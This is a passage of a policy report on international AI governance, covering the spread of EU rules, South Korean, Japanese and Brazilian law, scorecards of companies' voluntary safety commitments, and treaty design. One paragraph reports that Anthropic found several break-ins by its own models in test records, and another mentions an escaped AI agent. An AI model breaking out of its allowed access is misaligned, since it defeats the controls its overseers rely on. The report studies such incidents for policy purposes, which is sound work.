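The mapping is limited as evidence of influence because it describes a single date, so it can't show what changed after an agreement. Schwab and colleagues also built their categories partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, which made them more likely to find rules resembling those texts. They acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers their categories best. They didn't choose the sample at random, so the percentages may not hold for other countries.

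### How EU rules might spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to places where they have no legal force. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains how this could happen in two stages. The de facto effect occurs when a Guatemalan company meets EU requirements so that it can sell an AI product in the EU. Having paid to comply, the company may lobby its own government to impose the same requirements on its competitors at home, and the de jure effect occurs if the government agrees.

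The first stage worked well for data protection because companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and it made little sense to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the same will happen with AI. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, give the full EU documentation only to European customers. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive.

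Each side is probably right about different duties. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, a customer in Brazil will probably get the same refusals as one in France. But the developer can easily withhold its EU documentation from the Brazilian customer, and EU law does not require it to report incidents to Brazil's government.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating companies' compliance with EU rules as approval of European values, since a company may simply want to keep its customers. Okolo and Raji report a more practical concern among critics, that poorer countries may copy rules that don't suit their societies and that their regulators can't enforce.

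### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

South Korea, Japan and Brazil have taken quite different routes, so they are a useful test of how far EU rules have spread into law:

| | EU | South Korea | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | None | In criminal law, courts and elections; general bill pending |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with two other conditions | None | None |
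| Binding duty on developers to report serious incidents | Yes, for the most capable models | None by July 2026 | None | Only in the pending bill |
| Maximum fine for model developers under a general AI law | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | None in force |

**South Korea** is the strongest case for a de jure effect. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, five months after the EU published its law. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following the EU's Act and a Colorado law. The Korean law sets transparency rules for generative AI, stricter duties for "high-impact" uses and separate safety duties for the most powerful models. Some large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, much as they must in the EU.

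But South Korea changed some of the most important details. Its safety duties apply only if a model passes the 10^26 threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but South Korea's safety duties wouldn't apply to it. South Korea's threshold matches California's, which suggests that the drafters didn't draw only on EU law.

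The duties are also softer. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies offering high-impact AI only have to "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Park (2026), writing for the news site KoreaTechDesk, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won. Under the EU's 3% limit, a company with annual revenue of a trillion won could be fined a thousand times as much. The Korean ministry in charge has put off most fines for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

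Companies still aren't sure what the law requires. At an event in November 2026, a lawyer complained that it was unclear who had which duties, and that the law did too little to settle who was responsible when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would drop the labelling duty where AI had only helped with simple edits, such as correcting colours. The sponsors justified the first by citing threats from new models and the second by citing the burden on business, reasons that have little to do with copying the EU.

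Japan started the Hiroshima Process but has not adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI, as the EU has. Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes them as guidance. The guidelines cover safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The OECD Principles cover the same themes, but most texts on AI ethics do too, so the overlap is weak evidence that the Principles influenced the guidelines.

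Japanese guidance may have more force than its legal status suggests. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A company that ignores it may find it harder to win government contracts, and Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI is written almost entirely as requirements. This gives Japan a way to influence foreign developers that doesn't depend on EU law.

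**Brazil** has drafted a bill closer to the EU model. Introduced in 2023, it would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it was still before the legislature more than three years later. The body that governs Brazil's courts has adopted binding rules for the courts' own use of AI, including a duty to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. The electoral authority has set binding rules for those who distribute synthetic campaign material. Brazil has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, but none puts a general safety duty on a company such as OpenAI.

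The Brussels effect on legislation has therefore been limited in these three countries. South Korea adopted a structure similar to the AI Act's but with much weaker penalties, Brazil hasn't passed its bill, and Japan chose another approach. EU law can also give a government a reason not to legislate. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results said Switzerland has no rules on general-purpose AI because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

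### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers can't easily score companies on the G7's code, but the 2023 White House commitments are a reasonable substitute because the code covers all eight of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had taken the action in question. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76% of them, then settled the rest with their co-authors.

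The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices were already closer to the commitments.

Some results are less informative than they look. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, but many got full marks because they didn't make audio or image models. The eight that made them averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which most would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues thought encryption on Meta's platforms made child abuse harder to detect, but still gave the company the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety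 groups.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company scored above two-thirds, and if the other five had all scored that much, the average would have been about 21%.

A company that scored zero on weight security may have protected its weights well without disclosing it, which would be sensible up to a point. But for each of the three points available, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone steal their weights.

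The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023. A company that had already been testing its models for years would get the same points as one that started testing them because of its promise.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the commitment by then. Those it judged to have fallen short included Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had published nothing.

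METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes 12 companies with published frameworks and eight signatories without one for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, lists the same 12 companies. The signatories that missed the deadline didn't catch up in the following months, although their delay was public.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

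The Seoul commitments are much less demanding than the rules for a nuclear plant, so these low scores don't mean that companies broke their promises. The scores also measure documents rather than behaviour. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, even though setting a threshold for intolerable risk was a central part of the Seoul promise. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether they had kept their word.

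The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices in general, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The grades depend partly on the reviewers' views. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. Mistral was one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about the company.

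Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, a finding that depends less on the grading. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. As in the payoff table, each company is reluctant to stop while its rivals carry on. The retreat also undermines the stopping rule in the Seoul commitments.

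### Promises outsiders can check

Promises differ in how much an outsider can find out about whether a company has kept them:

| Promise | What outsiders can see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | The report | All 16 White House signatories did so |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Whether it exists, and its date | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories had one soon after the deadline |
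| Reward people who report flaws | The terms of the scheme | 8 of 16 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Only what the company discloses | 11 of 16 companies scored zero |
| Stop if risks become intolerable | Very little until a model reaches the limit | Four leading developers weakened earlier pledges |

Companies don't always keep their promises, even when outsiders can check. Publishing the terms of a reward scheme is easy, yet half the companies got no points for it. Visibility does, however, let journalists, customers and rivals complain about a particular failure. They can point out that Mistral had no framework in February 2025, but they can only guess how well it protected its weights.

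Outsiders with access to a company could check more of its promises. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The evaluators will know whether they get that access, so they could contradict the company if it falsely claimed to have kept the promise. That works only if they are free to speak publicly and don't depend on Anthropic for most of their income.

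Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers of foundation models became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before, though many had made public commitments by then.

### Did the agreements cause the change?

The strongest sign that the Seoul commitments had an effect is that several companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, published their frameworks within days of the deadline. Demand from customers or investors is unlikely to explain that timing. But other developers had started publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The summit therefore spread an existing practice, and probably made some companies adopt it sooner.

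A comparison with companies that didn't sign would help, but few frontier developers haven't signed. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published a full framework. The two that hadn't signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are both Chinese, and neither had published one. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, did sign but hasn't published one either. The lack of frameworks among the Chinese companies may therefore have more to do with Chinese regulation or business habits than with who signed.

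Companies also have commercial reasons to publish safety policies. A bank may want to see one before it lets a model handle customers' accounts, and an investor may worry about lawsuits. A developer without a policy also looks careless once a few leading rivals have one. Stelling and colleagues note that safety policies can help with recruitment too.

Rivals can influence a company's safety work more directly than international agreements can. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins by its models, and later a fourth. No international agreement required it to search then. Its promises to monitor risks may have made it more willing to do so, but OpenAI's disclosure evidently prompted the search.

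### What binding rules add

The clearest example of a government changing a product is the US export control that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, though it did not result from an international agreement. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, cited the episode as a reason for the country to keep building its own models.

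Laws have also changed company documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and EU law approached. As at Seoul, the evidence is the timing, but a company without a framework now risks a fine. The institute also found that some of these documents lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release.

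Australia is preparing legislation on risk assessment and incident reporting, and New York has begun registering the companies that its AI safety law will cover, according to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. These laws require practices that the G7 and the Seoul summit had only encouraged. The voluntary agreements may have helped by giving legislators tested wording and showing that companies could comply, though neither effect is easy to prove.

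Non-binding rules can change products. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now do so. Financial regulators have similar influence. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI may put its licence at risk, even though the guidance is not law. In both cases, companies deal with an authority that can act against them later, whereas the OECD and the hosts of AI summits have no such power over developers.

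Making a company's own promises enforceable can encourage it to make vaguer ones. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Cautious lawyers may prefer a promise to "consider appropriate measures" over a promise to stop training at a precise level of risk, because the vaguer wording gives the state almost nothing to enforce. The EU's approach is less open to this problem because its Code of Practice specifies much of what a framework must contain.

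## Whether including more countries slows agreement

An agreement among more countries can take longer to reach without being shallower, although people who negotiate or study treaties often assume that adding members has both effects. A shallow agreement requires little of its members that they wouldn't have done anyway. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, report that 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38% in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986. The larger group also negotiated over services and patents, so its size can't explain the whole delay.

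The number of countries matters most when every member has a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of raising an objection it won't drop. Seven governments would then have an 87% chance of agreeing (0.98^7), 27 would have a 58% chance and 193 a 2% chance. In practice, governments tend to object in groups, and negotiators can often settle their objections, though this takes time. Under majority voting, one or two objectors make little difference. The UN General Assembly could appoint its scientific panel over American opposition, and most EU laws need only a qualified majority of governments.

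### The case for starting small

Many international organisations begin with a few members and grow. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this can be a rational strategy, because a group that starts small can end up with stricter rules than one that starts large.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven countries that pollute the same body of water. Country 1 wants the strictest limit and country 11 the loosest, and the members vote on one limit for everyone. They adopt the limit the middle member wants, because a majority would reject anything stricter or looser. If all eleven join, that is the limit country 6 wants, but if only the first five join, it is the much stricter limit country 3 wants. The five can then admit other countries once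 those countries are willing to accept a similar limit.

The six countries outside can pollute as much as they like, so a strict agreement among five may leave the water dirtier than a loose one among eleven. The strategy depends on outsiders joining later. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives some theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, a small group of signatories can grow large over time, and narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones.

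Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups make shallower first trade agreements because their members want such different things, but they expect this effect to disappear in follow-up agreements. If AI agreements work the same way, a shallow first agreement among many countries doesn't rule out a deeper one later.

### What changes if members can promise different things

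Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from assuming the same rule for every country. If country 11 refuses a strict limit, the others can give it a looser one without loosening their own. Letting countries 1 and 2 pollute more would not make the treaty more attractive to country 11.

In Gilligan's model, one country proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited country refuses, the talks go to another round, perhaps with a different proposer. A country accepts if the treaty is at least as good for it as continuing to negotiate. It keeps its promise if the others would punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for long enough.

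In one numerical example, four countries would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. The results are as follows:

| | Four willing countries together | Reluctant fifth country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty among the four | 1.46 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

In this example, the four willing countries cut their own emissions further when the reluctant one joins. That country's cut makes the treaty more valuable to them, so the proposer can ask more of them in return.

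The model depends on some generous assumptions. The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making any, but it joins because its refusal would stop the whole treaty. Most real treaties instead take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. The countries in the model also know exactly what each of the others will accept, so they reach a deal in the first round. The model therefore addresses the claim about depth but provides almost no evidence about speed.

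Separate limits could slow real negotiations considerably. The reluctant country in the example cuts its emissions by only a third, while three of the others cut theirs by 89%. If a government knows that reluctance will earn it a looser limit, it has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, and the others need time to find out whether it is bluffing. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a similar drawback of two-country agreements, which can suit each pair better but require many more negotiations. Five countries make 10 pairs, and 193 countries make 18,528.

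Gilligan acknowledges that the purpose of some agreements is to give every country the same rule. Countries that share a currency, for example, have to share a money supply. Likewise, the OECD's definition of an AI system saves companies work only if jurisdictions use the same wording. But a duty to test frontier models can vary between countries, because one government could require more tests than another and both would still reduce the risk.

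### An invented example with five states

The numbers in this example are invented. Five states hold all the world's frontier AI, and each has a limit on how strict a set of rules it would accept, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| State | Share of frontier AI | Strictest rules it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3 |
| B | 25% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 8 |
| D | 4% | 7 |
| E | 1% | 6 |

One simple way to score an agreement is to multiply the share of frontier AI it covers by the strictness of its rules. A common rule can't be stricter than the most reluctant member will accept.

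| Agreement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all five | 100% × 2 | 2.0 |
| One rule for C, D and E | 15% × 6 | 0.9 |
| One rule for everyone but B | 75% × 3 | 2.25 |
| A separate level for each | 60% × 3 + 25% × 2 + 10% × 8 + 4% × 7 + 1% × 6 | 3.44 |

The three keenest states can adopt strict rules, but they have so little frontier AI that their agreement scores lowest. Leaving out only B raises the score slightly. The agreement then covers only three-quarters of frontier AI, so the score rises only if the remaining states accept a strictness above 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7. They accept 3.

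Separate levels do best, but the five states may not need five different levels. If B accepted 2, A accepted 3, and C, D and E shared a level of 6, the score would be 3.2. Three levels would therefore capture most of the gain with less to negotiate.

These results also depend on the countries with the most AI being reluctant. If A and C swapped limits, an agreement that covered only A would score 60% × 8, or 4.8, far more than one rule for all would score. Starting small is a much better strategy when the most willing countries also have the most AI.

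The score leaves out several things that could reverse the ranking. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, safety depends on the lowest level of strictness anywhere. Separate levels would then be no better than a common rule of 2, and an agreement without B might be worth nothing. Developers could also move their work from A to B to escape the stricter rules. But A might accept a strictness of 5 if B did the same, so treating each state's limit as fixed may be too pessimistic.

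The comparison also depends on how long negotiations take. If the five states can negotiate a common rule in one year, it would be in force for four of the first five years and yield 8 points, at 2.0 a year. Separate levels, at 3.44 a year, would need about 2.3 years in force to match that, so they would yield more over the five years only if the states finished negotiating them within about 2.7 years.

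The score also assumes that everyone complies, and that a strictness of 6 reduces risk three times as much as a strictness of 2. It gives D and E almost no weight, though an AI incident could harm people there as badly as anywhere else.

### How long the AI agreements took

The real cases provide a rough test of the claim about speed. This table counts time from when a government or organisation formally began the work. For example, UNESCO's members asked for a text in November 2019, Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and Hoxtell dates the start of the Council of Europe talks to spring 2022.

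| Agreement | States involved | Months from start to adoption | Months from adoption until it applied | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | 2 | 4 | No public sign that it is working yet | Political promise |
| G7 Hiroshima code | 7 and the EU | 5 | 0, but 15 until companies could report | Soft law |
| EU AI Act | 27 | 37 | 8 for the first bans, 14 for new general-purpose models, 42 or more for high-risk uses | Binding law |
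| 2026 amendment to the AI Act | 27 | 8 | Less than 1 | Binding law |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | 5 | 0 | Soft law |
| OECD AI Principles | 42 | 12 | 0 | Soft law |
| Council of Europe treaty | 57 and the EU | About 25 | More than 30, and still waiting | Binding on states that ratify it |
| UNESCO recommendation | 193 | 24 | 0 | Soft law |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 193 | 8 | 6 until the panel's appointment, 10 until the first Dialogue | Creates two bodies but binds no state's AI policy |

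Larger groups tended to take longer. Across the nine agreements, the rank correlation between number of states and months to adoption is about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. With so few agreements, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

Whether a text is legally binding seems to affect speed more than the number of countries does. The three binding texts took a median of 25 months to adopt, compared with 6.5 months for the six non-binding texts. The 27 EU states spent more than three years on the AI Act, while UNESCO's 193 members agreed on their recommendation in two years. UNESCO's General Conference normally meets every two years, and its members adopted the text at the first regular session after they asked for it, so the meeting schedule may have delayed them more than their disagreements did.

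Two comparisons suggest that the number of countries doesn't by itself determine how quickly they agree. The G7 and the much larger group at Bletchley each took about five months to agree on a non-binding text in 2023. The 27 EU states took 37 months to agree on the AI Act but only 8 to agree on its amendment, which mostly postponed or reduced duties. Since the membership didn't change, something else must explain the difference.

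Detail probably also slows agreement. The AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, while the Hiroshima code has 11 actions. With each additional duty, governments and companies have more to object to, especially when breaking it could lead to a large fine. But the AI Act is both binding and very detailed, so its slow passage doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

Much of the wait after adoption also comes from making a treaty legally binding. Most important treaties need ratification, often by a legislature that took no part in the talks. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, cites the US Congress's failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a prominent example of this problem. According to Cihon and colleagues, the protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications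 to enter into force, so its large membership can hardly be the cause of the delay.

It is harder to test whether larger groups make shallower agreements, partly because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. For this reason, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a single trade-off is too simple. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding but vague, while the EU's Code of Practice is specific but voluntary, so which is deeper depends on whether binding force or specificity counts for more.

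Another difficulty is that members may do more or less than an agreement requires. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what members promise from what they do, and estimates what they do from how much more they trade with each other. AI governance has no comparable statistic, because researchers can count safety frameworks but not the accidents an agreement prevented.

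The table supports only cautious conclusions about speed too. The durations depend on the start date used. The Council of Europe took about five years if counted from 2019, when it began studying a treaty, and the OECD took about three if counted from its 2016 forum. Most of the quick agreements also came after the release of ChatGPT, when governments were in a hurry. The table includes only successful negotiations. No group of 193 states has tried to write a binding AI treaty, perhaps because governments expect it to be too slow, so the cases can't show how long one would take.

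### One central body or many

If more members make agreement harder, a single worldwide organisation for AI might struggle more than several smaller ones. Cihon and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and concluded that much would depend on how well states designed the central body.

A central body can have more power and save its members money. The World Trade Organization is so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single organisation also means fewer meetings to attend and fewer reports to write, which helps small governments and campaign groups most.

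Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty worsened the problem another was meant to address. Governments took decades to agree on an amendment to fix this. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, one body promoted open-weight models for poorer countries while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

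The main arguments against a central body are that it would be slow to create and hard to change. Companies would also have a single target for their lobbying, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues expect that such a body would have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Gilligan's model suggests that this trade-off is weaker if members can take on different duties.

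But giving countries different duties can also weaken an agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators reduced its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later announced its withdrawal anyway. In Gilligan's model, the reluctant country has to offer a real cut in exchange for lighter duties, whereas under the Paris Agreement a country can promise very little. The Council of Europe's treaty has the same weakness in its rules on private companies, because each party chooses for itself between the strict option and the loose one.

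Having several bodies lets governments choose the one that suits them, which can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the World Trade Organization over the protests of developing countries. But when talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, supporters of a ban negotiated a treaty outside it.

Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate their work and fill gaps without being told to. The record since then is mixed. The EU and the Council of Europe coordinated well by both adopting the OECD's definition of AI. But apart from the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had a binding duty in force for model developers to report serious incidents. Existing bodies seem better at sharing wording than at creating new duties.

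A central body could also start small and gain powers later. Roberts and colleagues note that states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 but gave it substantial powers only after concluding the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They add that fear of nuclear weapons was widely shared, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. An AI body therefore might not gain powers in the same way.

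### A small group that opens later

Several proposals try to combine the speed of a small group with the reach of a large one. The simplest is for a few countries to write the rules and invite others to join. The Hiroshima Process worked this way. The G7 wrote the code, and more than 50 governments then joined the process's Friends Group. Kerry and colleagues think the G7 has been more agile than larger groups because its members have similar views, plenty of experts and direct authority over many leading companies.

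Governments may refuse to join rules that they had no part in writing. Roberts and colleagues report that states left out of drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions declined to ratify them and pushed for a more representative process at the UN. The Friends Group avoided this problem mainly because it requires so little of its members. Avoiding it would be much harder with a binding agreement on frontier models.

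A small group also has to include the right countries. The three most eager states in the hypothetical example could agree quickly, but they would cover only 15% of frontier AI. In reality, the group would need at least the United States and probably China. Their rivalry makes a two-country deal difficult, but adding dozens of other countries wouldn't make it easier. The founding members could reduce later resentment by consulting other governments from the start and promising a date by which new members could propose amendments.

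### A framework treaty with later protocols

States could instead adopt a short treaty with general aims and a procedure for making decisions, then add detailed agreements, called protocols, on particular subjects. Each state would decide which protocols to join, so states could make different levels of commitment without a separate negotiation for every country.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty of this kind with an early protocol on severe risks. The protocol could divide AI into four levels:

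- Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated rules.
- Developers of higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were good enough safety measures.

A core group could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually, so that no state can endanger the rest.

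Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid treaty with a wide scope and, from the start, specific duties on issues where states already agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a similar structure for the UN, with one framework and annexes that governments could negotiate and implement.

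Child protection might be a good subject for a first annex. The Center on International Cooperation found that it stood out among the themes of the first Global Dialogue, and the EU added its ban on AI-generated child abuse material within months. Governments could test the procedure with a modest duty, such as sharing information about companies that sell tools for making this material, before trying it on frontier models.

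The danger is that governments sign the general treaty, take the credit and never agree on the protocols. Each protocol requires a new negotiation and usually its own ratification. Climate negotiators used this method for the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force eleven years after talks began. That would be far too long for AI. The ozone agreements are a more encouraging precedent. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. According to Gilligan, the protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals it covered.

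The Montreal Protocol started with a fairly small group that included the countries that mattered most, and it set different limits for different members. An AI protocol could copy both features. However, chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned products, while a state asked to delay a frontier model may have no substitute for it and may fear that a rival will finish first.

The Council of Europe's treaty is already a framework, so its parties could add protocols once it is in force. But its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it largely excludes research and defence, so a protocol on training frontier models would fit awkwardly.

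### Certifying countries

An international body could also certify countries whose laws and regulators meet a minimum standard. Members might then sell advanced chips only to certified countries, or refuse to import AI products from the others. Aviation works a little like this. The UN's aviation agency checks how well governments supervise airlines, and a country can restrict flights from places with poor supervision.

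Certification could start with a few countries and spread quickly, because outsiders would lose business until they qualified. Each government could also meet the standard through its own laws. A country without frontier developers might need only a law against misuse and a body to receive incident reports, while the United States would need to inspect laboratories.

The problem is checking a powerful government that wants to cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI models in use. Commercial companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings involve judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

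Those methods apply to models in use, so they don't show whether inspectors could detect a large training run. A certificate for the United States or China would still depend partly on trust. Revoking it would also be hard. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so countries that stopped trading AI with it might hurt themselves more than they hurt the United States. A certifier could discipline a small country much more easily, and small countries would have good reason to call that unfair.

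### Linked networks

Kerry and colleagues would keep the many existing bodies and connect them better. They compare this to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If the UN can't agree on something, the G7 might, and the OECD can then develop it and pass it on to a wider group. The OECD Principles, which grew out of a study that Japan proposed to the G7 in 2016, reached the G20 this way.

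Having several bodies work on AI governance in parallel allows both speed and breadth, because none has to wait for the others. It also limits the damage from mistakes, since one body can try an approach that the others copy only if it works. Kerry and colleagues admit the internet is an imperfect model. Its loosely organised governance has lasted, but engineers had to add security and privacy later, and its networks also spread harmful information.

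The links between international bodies have mostly spread texts that place few demands on governments. The G20 can easily adopt a definition or a set of principles from the OECD, but each country's legislature has to approve a duty to report incidents. In a network, a task such as warning a country like Brazil about an escaped AI agent may also go undone because every member expects another to do it.

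Roberts and colleagues suggest giving the network shared goals, better information sharing and a way to settle conflicts between bodies. They also think the G20 could ask the OECD to work on particular AI problems, as it has done with international tax. The OECD would supply the experts, and the request would come from a group that includes China, India and Brazil. Roberts and colleagues doubt the G20 would agree, partly because China prefers to work through the UN. Even if it did, the OECD could only recommend rules, and each government would decide whether to make them law.
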